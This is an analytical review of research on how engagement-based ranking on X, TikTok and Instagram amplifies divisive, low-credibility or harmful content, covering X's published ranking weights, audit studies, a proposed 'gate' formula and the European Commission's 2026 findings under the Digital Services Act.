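Switching ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06, a change that was not statistically significant at the usual level. To see what the ranking promoted, the researchers used a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds. Of the participants, 784 ran it at the start and 599 at the end.

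| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimated that the ranked feed contained 58.1% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

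Switching ranking on also moved opinions to the right. Participants became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their overall index of views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching ranking off changed none of these views. A small sample can't explain the lack of change, because three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment.

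Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because ranking changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after going back to the chronological feed. This could explain why the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched ranking off, found no change in polarisation. However, the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and the researchers can't rule out that they differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

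Neither switch changed party loyalty or hostility between supporters of different parties. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a more targeted change and found that moving hostile posts up or down did affect this hostility.

The finding about follows also points to a weakness in using the chronological feed as a baseline. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, participants' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This estimate is imprecise, since the increase was 9 percentage points with a range of 2.6 to 15.5. If ranking gradually makes the chronological feed resemble the ranked one, a paired-feed audit of long-standing users will underestimate ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their own design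 has this problem.

### Posts from low-credibility sources

These three audits show that X amplifies divisive posts, but they don't show that engagement ranking outweighs content moderation. The researchers had no record of which posts X had flagged, and an angry post about the other party usually breaks no rule. Low-credibility sources are closer to what moderation is meant to limit, but the credibility ratings come from outsiders, and X's own assessment of the publishers is unknown.

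*Evaluating Twitter's algorithmic amplification of low-credibility content* (Corsi, 2024) uses view counts, which Twitter had recently begun to provide, for about 2.7 million English-language posts on Covid-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Corsi had no access to anyone's feed. He scored the websites linked in the posts from 0 to 1 using a database of expert ratings, and counted scores of 0.4 or less as low credibility and 0.6 or more as high. This left 87,769 posts in the low group and 187,643 in the high group.

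A simple comparison of views would mislead if one group of posts came from authors with more followers. Corsi therefore sorted posts into four bands by engagement and four by the author's followers, making 16 cells, and drew 1,000 random samples that balanced the groups across the cells. In the 2023 preprint, Corsi reports that low-credibility posts received 19.2% more views on average for Covid-19 and 95.8% more for climate change. They received more views in 84.4% of the Covid-19 samples and 97.9% of the climate samples.

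Most of the difference came from the cell with the highest engagement and the most followers, where the gaps were 30.2% and 129%. That makes the result harder to interpret because the top bands have no upper limit, so a post with a few hundred likes could share a cell with one that has fifty thousand. If low-credibility posts tended to be nearer the top of those bands, they would have more views even if Twitter treated every post alike. View counts also include views from the chronological feed, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

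The credibility ratings also have limits. The most-viewed low-credibility post in the top cell linked to a Daily Mail article claiming that an army unit had spied on critics of Britain's lockdown. The post counted as low-credibility because of the newspaper's rating, and the study did not check the article itself.

Corsi also examined Twitter's old verification badges, which confirmed only that prominent users were who they claimed to be. The gap in views between low- and high-credibility posts was wider among verified accounts than overall, by 155 percentage points for Covid-19 and 138 points for climate change. Corsi suggests that the badge acted as a credibility signal in the ranking and so helped spread unreliable content.

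Repeating this work has become harder because X has restricted researchers' access to its data since June 2023. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) works around the restriction by using two public datasets that include view counts, one on the 2024 US election and one on military aid in the war in Ukraine.

Paul Bouchaud, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi published a paired-feed audit of Twitter in 2023. According to Milli and colleagues, the ranked feed contained more emotional posts than the chronological one. This result supports their own finding about emotion but is not evidence about credibility.

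In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) studied the posts by strangers that make up about half of the For You feed. These posts have no chronological baseline because the user doesn't follow the people who wrote them, so the researchers built a baseline from test accounts. They created 120, divided equally among left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral accounts, and collected 9.79 million posts from their feeds between 2 October and 19 November 2024. The balanced accounts followed media and politicians from both sides, and the neutral ones followed nobody.

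For each author whose posts appeared, they calculated an exposure score E, the number of appearances per 1,000 posts, with more weight for posts near the top of the feed. For left-leaning accounts, amplification was

$$a = \frac{E_{\text{left}} + 1}{E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1$$

If a politician scores 5 in the left-leaning accounts' feeds and 2 in the balanced accounts' feeds, amplification is (5 + 1)/(2 + 1) − 1, or 100%. Adding 1 to each score avoids dividing by zero when an author never appears in the balanced feeds.

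Both left- and right-leaning accounts saw more strangers who shared their politics and fewer who did not. A few very popular users took up much of every group's feed, and the neutral accounts received mostly right-leaning political content. The test accounts never liked or replied to anything, which kept the groups comparable but excluded the feedback from replies that Epstein and colleagues describe. The audit measured authors' politics but did not measure their reliability.

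The evidence on reliability is mixed and indirect. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which Twitter's ranking gave users higher-quality news, contrary to what Corsi's figures suggest.

### Whether users or rankings favour poor sources

Unreliable news may do well on ranked feeds because people prefer to like and share it, not because of the ranking. If so, it should do well on any platform. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) tested this on almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, LinkedIn and Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

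The analysis compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts. It therefore relied on people who share both good and bad sources, so a popular account that shares only conspiracy sites couldn't distort the result. On all seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's links to better ones. Across platforms, the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more engagement than the highest-quality ones. The relationship was particularly strong on Mastodon, which has a chronological feed, so engagement ranking can't be its only cause.

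Better sources still received far more engagement in total, because people shared them much more often. The gap seems to come more from weak engagement with well-known newspapers, such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, than from unusually high engagement with bad sites. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's ranked feed showed fewer posts from news organisations. A ranking that rewards likes and replies would push these newspapers down without taking their quality into account.

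The Mastodon result is a serious objection to blaming ranking for the popularity of poor sources, but it doesn't rule out that ranking contributes. On a platform that ranks by engagement, unlike on Mastodon, an extra like can move a post up users' feeds, so a small preference among users could become a larger difference in exposure.

The objection carries less weight against the findings on anger. Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each participant, and participants said the political posts in the ranked feed were less welcome than those in the other. Users do favour some of this content in the sense that they react to it, but they also seem to know that what they click on differs from what they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults clearly distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that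 an ideal feed should prioritise.

X was the only platform where Mosleh and colleagues could measure views as well as engagement. Lower-quality links also got more views, but this relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. If X's ranking had turned the whole engagement advantage into views, the two relationships should have been closer in strength. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X may limit the distribution of low-quality links because some groups of users never engage with them, or that the people who reshare such links may have few followers. Effective demotion of low-quality links by X would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing these explanations would require X's records of which links it had demoted and how many views came from each feed.

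## X: what a different ranking formula would cost in engagement

X has published enough of its ranking software for outsiders to estimate what a different formula would do. In March 2023 it released the weights it gave to predicted actions, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

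The 2025 release left out the numbers, and heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that X also omitted them when it published the structure of its new system in January 2026. On 13 August 2026, X again released working weights and also released the code that filters posts.

### The weights of August 2026

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report on the release, gives the main weights:

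| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote (a repost with a comment) | 5 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

People soon divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The software multiplies each weight by the chance that the viewer will take the action, not by the number of people who have already taken it. X also explained that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, that adds 0.01 points. If the chance of a report is a thousand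 times lower, it subtracts about 0.0047 points, so for a typical post the report term takes away less than half of what the like term adds.

These weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick interprets a release from around the start of December 2026 as giving a like a weight of 0.708 and "Not interested" a weight of −55.72.

### How labels and filters affect a post

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the August code, describes what happens after scoring. From a few thousand candidate posts, the software keeps the 50 with the highest scores, then decides whether to allow each one, cover it with a warning screen or drop it. The feed shows 35 posts, and the extra 15 are there to replace any that are dropped.

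X applies stricter checks to posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Twenty-six checks apply only to these posts, including one that uses a spam classifier tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A post with that label can therefore disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see it. According to Antipov, X's other labels cover malicious links, sexual and violent images, abuse, inciting hatred, violent speech, impersonation and breaking its election rules. Some election labels restrict a post to its author's own page.

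A post that X hides from non-followers may keep its full score among followers, but X intends this, so it is not a case of engagement ranking overriding moderation. The larger gap is that Antipov's list of labels has none for unreliable news sources, although Mick's list of things that hurt an account includes a pinned post linking to a "low-rated site".

A newer group of labels changes the score itself. In November, X added labels for posts that try to get people to reply, share or click, and Mick found that the software now looks them up for the top 200 candidates. If a post is labeled as reply bait, its predicted replies earn no points. At the normal weight, a labeled post with a 1% chance of a reply would lose 0.05 points, as much as a 10% chance of a like earned in August. Mick couldn't confirm that the change is live, because the last switch that controls it is missing from the public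 code.

Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that people who post at least ten times a month will be able to download a file showing whether X has labelled their account or posts. The file contains totals, so even a researcher who collected many files couldn't match a particular label to a particular post's reach.

### Quick reactions in place of replies

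Li and Gao used the 2023 formula to test their argument that a weighted sum favours low-credibility sources. Under that formula, a 27-percentage-point increase in the predicted chance of a like counts as much as a one-point increase in the predicted chance of a reply. Li and Gao call likes and retweets fast signals, because each takes one click, and replies and quotes slow signals, because people have to write something.

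Their dataset contains 40.3 million posts about the US election, from May to November 2024. They labelled a post low-credibility if it linked to a site on Iffy+, a list of unreliable publishers, and high-credibility if it linked to one on their own list of mainstream outlets. Only 2.2% of the posts got a label, mostly because nine in ten contained no link.

Among 18,884 labelled original posts, low-credibility posts averaged about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones (a ratio of 0.334, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.51). Corsi found that low-credibility posts got more views, but he compared posts with similar engagement from authors with similar followings, whereas a raw average also reflects differences in audience size, such as the large audience of a national newspaper.

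Low-credibility and high-credibility posts drew different kinds of engagement. Li and Gao matched 3,116 low-credibility posts with 6,853 high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. The low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 retweets, and the high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 retweets. Likes were almost equal. On average, replies made up 33% of a low-credibility post's combined replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46% for a high-credibility post. This comparison needs no simulation and is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism.

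### The proposed gate

To test other formulas, Li and Gao built their own version of X's 2023 ranker and trained it on the election posts. It predicts replies, retweets, likes and quotes. They used X's published weights for the first three and chose 2.0 for quotes, which the 2023 formula didn't include. Their proposal keeps the usual sum S but multiplies it by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1:

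$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/s}}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how abruptly the gate opens. A post keeps half its score at the threshold, nearly all of it far above it, and almost none far below it, however many likes the software predicts.

An invented example with two posts, leaving quotes aside, shows why changing a weight is different from adding a gate:

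| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reply | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Chance of a retweet | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.097 | 0.0875 |
| Score with the reply weight cut to 5.0 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| Score with the 2023 weights and a gate (θ = 0.05, s = 0.01) | 0.009 | 0.075 |

With the 2023 weights, post A gets 0.027 points from replies, 0.02 from retweets and 0.05 from likes. Post B gets most of its points from replies (0.0675) but still ranks below A. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0, as X has done, widens A's lead. The gate puts B ahead because A's reply points are well below the 0.05 threshold, so A keeps only 9% of its score, while B's are above it and B keeps 85%.

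The thresholds in the study are much higher, from 0.5 to 2.2, because the rebuilt ranker predicts higher probabilities. It predicts about a 25% chance of a reply for the average matched post, whereas replies in the election data amount to roughly 0.2% of impressions. The rebuilt ranker uses only 18 features of the post, its author and the time of day, while X's version uses several thousand. It uses no information about the viewer, so each post has the same score for everybody.

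### How large the simulated effect is

Li and Gao simulated the spread of 2,500 posts from each group under different formulas. With θ at 2, the low-credibility share of exposure fell by 8.1% and the high-credibility share rose by 6.4%. These changes imply that low-credibility posts started with about 44% of the exposure and ended with about 41%.

They describe this as narrowing a gap in credibility. But low-credibility posts already got less exposure than high-credibility ones, both in the simulation and on X, and the gate widened that difference. This may still be desirable, since what matters is whether low-credibility posts get more exposure than they would under a better formula. The study hasn't, however, found that X shows unreliable sources more than reliable ones.

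Changing the weights did much less than adding the gate. Of 2,083 combinations of weights, 74% made the difference worse by Li and Gao's measure, and only 1% achieved even half of what the gate did. Counting only replies and quotes achieved 6.9% of the gate's effect. The best combination achieved about 75%, but it ranked posts purely by their chance of being quoted, which would produce a very different feed.

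They also tried the 2026 weights of 5.0 for replies and quotes and found no significant change in the difference between the groups. This is weak evidence about X's current feed, because the real formula now gives large weights to copied links, direct messages and several negative reactions, none of which the rebuilt ranker predicts.

In the simulation, the gate would not reduce engagement. With θ at 1, expected engagement per exposure rose by 17%, because the ranker predicted more reactions to the posts that gained exposure. The simulation didn't measure real users' reactions, so the figure depends on the ranker's predictions being right.

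Another reason the gate loses little engagement is that it hardly changes the top of the ranking. The top 10% of posts were the same with and without it, as were at least 98% of the top 20%. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, or roughly the top 1%. If the same pattern held within each user's candidates, many people would see almost the same posts as before.

The simulation could still show an effect because it gives every post, including those in the middle of the ranking, exposure in proportion to its score. Real exposure is more concentrated, since the top tenth of labelled posts received 98% of actual impressions but 83% of simulated exposure. A gate that mainly reorders the middle would therefore probably do less on X than in the simulation. A platform would have to make the gate stricter to change what people see first, and how much engagement it would lose by doing so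 is unknown.

### False claims and angry replies

The gate also fails to pick out false posts. A language model rated the claims in 400 of the labelled posts without information on how credible their sources were, and the gate lowered the misleading ones slightly less than the rest. Li and Gao also checked 851 posts that had at least one Community Note (a context note written by users), almost all of them marked as misleading. These posts relied less on likes and retweets than similar posts without notes, so the gate would have lowered them less too.

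A likely explanation is that people reply to false claims to dispute them, which would also undermine the premise that replies are thoughtful. Epstein and colleagues found that X users often reply to posts they object to, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the problem as an algorithm that wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. In the example above, post B might be a careful article that people want to discuss or an insult that infuriates them. Either way, it has a 0.5% chance of a reply and passes the gate.

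Li and Gao support their premise by showing that replies make up more of the engagement on longer posts and on posts by authors who appear on many users' lists. But prominent people also attract a lot of abuse. The gate still worked when they divided the four actions into fast and slow in three other ways, but their data don't distinguish considered replies from hostile ones. A platform that adopted the gate could reduce the reach of unreliable websites but increase the reach of posts that start fights.

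X has dealt with replies differently, by raising the reply weight for original posts when the poster and the viewer follow each other. Bier described this as multiplying the prediction by 15, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the software adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes replies to these mutual followers worth four times as much as replies to strangers. This rewards conversation between mutual followers and leaves strangers with less to gain from posts that provoke arguments.

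Mick also found an unused rule that resembles Li and Gao's gate. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, a pattern labeled "negativity" in X's code. In the matched election posts, low-credibility sources averaged about 46 reposts per 100 likes and high-credibility sources about 40. Both averages are well above 7, so the rule would penalize typical political news from both kinds of source, which may be one reason X has left it switched off.

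Li and Gao address false claims by adding a moderation signal. They trained a text classifier on the 400 rated posts and multiplied the gated score by a second gate that closes as the classifier grows more confident that a post is misleading. At full strength, the second gate undid much of the first one's effect, because the posts it flagged tended to draw more replies. At a low strength, misleading posts fell further than others, and the posts most dependent on quick reactions still fell by 97% as much as before. With so few training examples, this only demonstrates that the two gates can work together, as Li and Gao acknowledge.

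### What changes to the feed cost with real users

The reranking experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (Science, 2025), mentioned earlier for its effect on partisan hostility, also measured how changing the order of posts on X affected engagement. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American users browsed X with an extension that could rearrange their ranked feed. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. In one trial the extension made these posts less prominent for a random group of participants, and in a parallel trial it made them more prominent.

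Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing less of this content made their ratings about two points warmer, and seeing more made them about two points colder. That is a small change for one person, but it came from reordering some posts for ten days. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Reducing the hostile posts also led participants to spend less time on X and view fewer posts, though they tended to like and repost at a higher rate. Strongly demoting posts that users considered bad for the world had likewise led people to open Facebook less often. Li and Gao's simulation couldn't have shown such a drop in use, because it held total exposure fixed.

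Ten days is too short to tell whether the loss in engagement would last, because the early result of Facebook's two-year test of quality terms later reversed. A browser extension also can't rearrange the feed in X's phone app or change what people post.

The loss of engagement also depends on what the new ranking replaces. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, giving up X's ranked feed altogether caused no statistically significant drop in engagement. This suggests that X's existing users don't quickly leave when their feed becomes less engaging. It doesn't show that reordering a few hostile posts reduces engagement more than abandoning ranking does, because the two experiments recruited different people and measured engagement differently.

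As far as anyone knows, X did not flag the posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved. The experiment therefore estimates how much engagement X would lose by adding a moderation signal, but doesn't show engagement overriding one it already had.

In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) try to limit the loss of engagement by keeping the new feed close to the old one. They use Community Notes and a language model that consults news articles to estimate how likely a human rater is to find each post free of misinformation. They then look for an order that puts credible posts higher without moving posts far from where X had placed them. They measure that movement by adding up the number of places each post shifts. If the fifth post moves to the top and the four above it each drop one place, the total is 4 + 4 = 8.

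The method needs no access to X's scores, so it could run in a browser extension. The reordered feeds came within 7% of the best available trade-offs between credibility and movement. But eight places of movement doesn't measure lost engagement, because moving one very popular post down a single place could lose more clicks than rearranging ten that nobody reads. Bayiz and colleagues didn't show the reordered feeds to users, so they couldn't measure that loss. All their posts came from the Community Notes dataset, where disputed claims were far more common than in an ordinary feed.

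A controlled experiment with people is more informative about behaviour, though it was not run on X. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues built a news site to test the kind of model that Germano and colleagues had applied to Facebook. They first recorded how 432 Americans chose among randomly ordered articles. People with strong political views liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists.

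In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to earlier participants' choices. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other counted each like or share as 100 extra clicks and gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing users separate rankings. In the second version, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. The articles people chose became more extreme on all four topics, though the increase for climate change was not statistically significant.

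The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so it can't separate their effects on people. Simulations based on the first group's behaviour suggest that personalisation mattered more. D'Ignazi and colleagues also can't say how much engagement the calmer ranking would lose, because every participant had to open exactly one article per topic and couldn't close the page instead.

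## TikTok and Instagram: test accounts and the European Commission's findings

X's published weights mostly reward deliberate acts such as replying or copying a link. TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's Reels play one short video at a time, so staying or swiping away is itself a signal for the ranking. Auditors therefore train test accounts on these feeds by having them play some videos to the end and skip the rest. But viewing time doesn't show why someone watched, since people watch videos that upset them as well as videos they enjoy.

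### Simulated interests on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts on TikTok's website through American internet addresses, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They gave each September account an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics, with half the accounts on each side of their topic.

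Each test account first searched TikTok for phrases such as "NASA lies flat earth truth" or "debunking flat earth theory", then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 matching videos, playing each in full. After a day's pause, it opened the For You feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each recommended video's title, description and transcript to classify whether it matched the account's topic and stance. If it did, the account again watched, liked and bookmarked it. If not, the account swiped on after one or two seconds. On videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model classified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time, and it was least accurate on vaccine videos.

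All 64 accounts also had cooking as a neutral interest. Half searched for cooking videos before searching for their polarising topic. The other half searched only for the polarising topic but still watched any cooking videos TikTok recommended.

The researchers counted the videos in each half-hour block and scored the block from −1 (all cooking) to 1 (all polarising). On such a scale, a block with 30 polarising videos and 10 cooking videos scores (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. "Drift" is the change in this score over the 15 days. A similar scale compares the two sides of a topic.

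In the feeds of accounts that had searched for both cooking and a polarising topic, videos on these subjects soon made up about 70% of the total, but nearly all were about cooking. Searching for the polarising topic again after three days made little difference. The accounts that had searched only for a polarising topic had more varied results. The table shows how many videos on each topic TikTok recommended to the eight accounts interested in it.

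| Topic | Videos in 15 days | Per account per day | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 0.05 | Mostly unrelated videos, then cooking |
| Vaccination | 126 | 1.1 | A few at the start, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | 6.1 | Rising at first, with cooking ahead after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | 42.6 | Mostly steady, at about 60–80% of videos |

Pecher and colleagues argue that popularity can't fully explain these differences, because people have used the leading hashtags on vaccines and on US politics about equally often. That leaves moderation as a plausible cause. But hashtag counts don't measure how long people watch the videos, which probably affects the ranking more.

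The vaccine results are the most consistent with moderation. Accounts that had searched for anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days, and TikTok recommended more anti-vaccine videos to accounts that had searched for pro-vaccine videos than to them. Demoting false claims can't explain the climate results, because accounts looking for videos that supported climate science received hardly any either. TikTok may restrict the whole subject, since the researchers often got a notice that the topic was unavailable when they tested search phrases about climate change.

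The results for flat earth showed the opposite pattern. Accounts that had searched for debunking videos received an average of eight videos on the subject, while accounts that had searched for the theory received far more, most of them promoting it. If TikTok considers videos promoting the theory harmful, as YouTube does, its demotion was too weak to keep them out of those feeds in the first few days. But TikTok may not flag them at all, and they may outnumber other videos on the subject.

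Since every account also liked cooking, TikTok could keep it watching without showing it any conspiracy videos. The feed of a believer who skips recipes might stay on flat-earth videos much longer. The accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video, so the audit can't isolate the effect of watching.

The four accounts from January 2026 watched political videos from both sides equally. Left-leaning videos rose from roughly 85% to 90% of the political videos in their feeds (from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1, all left-leaning, to 1, all right-leaning). An audit by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues during the 2024 presidential race had found a tilt towards Republican content. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may have affected their result, and both audits may have been right when they ran. Several members of Pecher's team had already published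 a paper on TikTok audits with the subtitle "Poor Reproducibility and Short-term Validity of Findings".

TikTok's American operation also took on new investors under a deal in January 2026. Tama Leaver, a professor of internet studies, considers the US version "almost a complete fork" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If he is right, audits run through American addresses reveal less and less about what Europeans see.

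### Videos about sadness and suicide

Amnesty International has tested whether TikTok's For You feed repeatedly shows videos about depression and suicide. In 2023 it reported on automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and showed an interest in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos they were shown were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the rate for accounts without that interest. Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that young people and bereaved parents told Amnesty the feed had normalised and worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm.

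The 2023 figure is much more useful than a count alone because the comparison with uninterested accounts links the increase to what the accounts watched. It doesn't show what a typical teenager sees, since an account built to watch such videos does so more consistently than most people. The researchers also defined "potentially harmful" themselves, and many videos that fit their definition don't break any rules.

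Declaring a young age on TikTok may do little to protect users from harmful content. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Linda Xue and others that found no difference in exposure between youth and adult accounts.

TikTok probably has better evidence than any outsider. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, obtained by Bloomberg, of changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

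Control groups are a normal way to test whether a safeguard works, but TikTok withheld this one from people who may have needed it. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, it can calculate how many such videos the safeguard keeps out of a feed and how much it reduces viewing time. Outside auditors can only estimate the first number and cannot measure the second.

### Antisemitic videos on Instagram

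In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a research group that studies antisemitism, reported on tests with several new Instagram accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes the tests in *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, an article for the technology site Futurism. On one account, the top result for "synagogue" showed an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist and had more than a million views. The researchers then watched a series of antisemitic Reels, and in less than an hour nearly every post on the account's home page was antisemitic. More than half of those posts came from verified accounts.

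Meta replied that the report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations", that it had removed none of its protections against antisemitism, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed the same since 2025.

Futurism then ran its own test, recounted in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The reporter created a new account and searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results mixed travel videos and posts about Jewish culture with hateful memes. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. The same searches then returned almost nothing else. Instagram also began to recommend racial pseudoscience and misogynistic videos, which the reporter had never searched for.

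According to the article's opening, the reporter only searched for neutral terms, but the reporter later mentions tapping on some of the hateful posts and scrolling through accounts that shared them. On a feed that learns from viewing, this counts as engagement even without a like or a follow. Meta's similar objection, that creating an account "to specifically engage with certain content" does not represent any genuine use, is too strong, because a curious teenager might well search for "Judaism" and stop at a shocking video. But neither test shows how many people do this, or how quickly the feed would return to normal if they moved on.

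Without a second new account that made the same searches but opened only the travel videos, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the searches and how much from the tapping. Neither article reports how many posts the testers saw or how they classified them, so the tests yield no rate to compare with another month or platform.

The tests do show that Instagram recommended such posts. Some of them claimed that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions, which Meta's rules forbid. Meta's prevalence figure doesn't contradict this, because it is an average. If half the posts seen by one user in a thousand were hateful and nobody else saw any, the overall rate would be only 0.05%. The figure also counts only violations of Meta's own rules. In January 2025 the company lifted restrictions on some topics, so the rate could stay the same even if posts that would have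 broken the old rules became more common.

Whether engagement ranking overrode moderation is a separate question. Meta may never have flagged these posts, especially since it announced at the same time that it would focus enforcement on illegal content and severe violations. If so, the ranking had no moderation decision to override, and the failure was in detection or in Meta's decision to look for fewer violations.

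### What EU law requires of a ranking

The Digital Services Act puts the burden of producing evidence on the platform. Under Article 34, the platform's risk assessment must cover whether and how the design of its recommender influences each risk. Article 35 requires the platform to respond with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The platform must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

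Test accounts break TikTok's terms of service, but Pecher and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the act, which covers researchers' access to data, permits them for the study of systemic risks. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission issued preliminary findings in October 2025 on how TikTok handles researchers' access to public data.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok assessed its own risks in 2025. The company acknowledged that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm people even when each video follows its rules. It grouped this risk with others, such as extended use and harmful social comparison, under "Online Engagement Risks", which it rated medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Because a single rating covers so many risks, it is hard to tell how TikTok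 judged the part its recommender plays.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which avoids recommending a run of similar videos on certain themes. This is an unusual moderation signal because TikTok judges the repetition to be harmful, rather than any one video. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. If it allowed one video in five on a theme, someone who watched 200 videos in a day could still see 40 on that theme.

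Isola also points out that TikTok supported its medium rating with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because it applies to videos that TikTok doesn't remove. TikTok reported how many people had used the tools that users control, but not whether their feeds had changed.

An independent auditor could close this gap by testing what the feed recommends. Pecher and colleagues note that audit reports under the act had already recorded problems on TikTok. They cite *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), in which Sara Solarova and others, two of whom co-wrote the TikTok audit, argue for using algorithmic audits to strengthen compliance. Checking that a company has a dispersion system and a written procedure for it is much easier than measuring how many similar videos still get through. The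 platform also pays the auditor, which gives it some influence over how thorough the audit is.

### The Commission's findings of 2026

The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, can investigate them directly. When it believes a company has broken the law, it publishes preliminary findings before deciding the case. It issued three sets of these findings about recommender systems in 2026.

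| Date | Platform | Subject | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes | Give more weight to stated preferences, stop using viewing time, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

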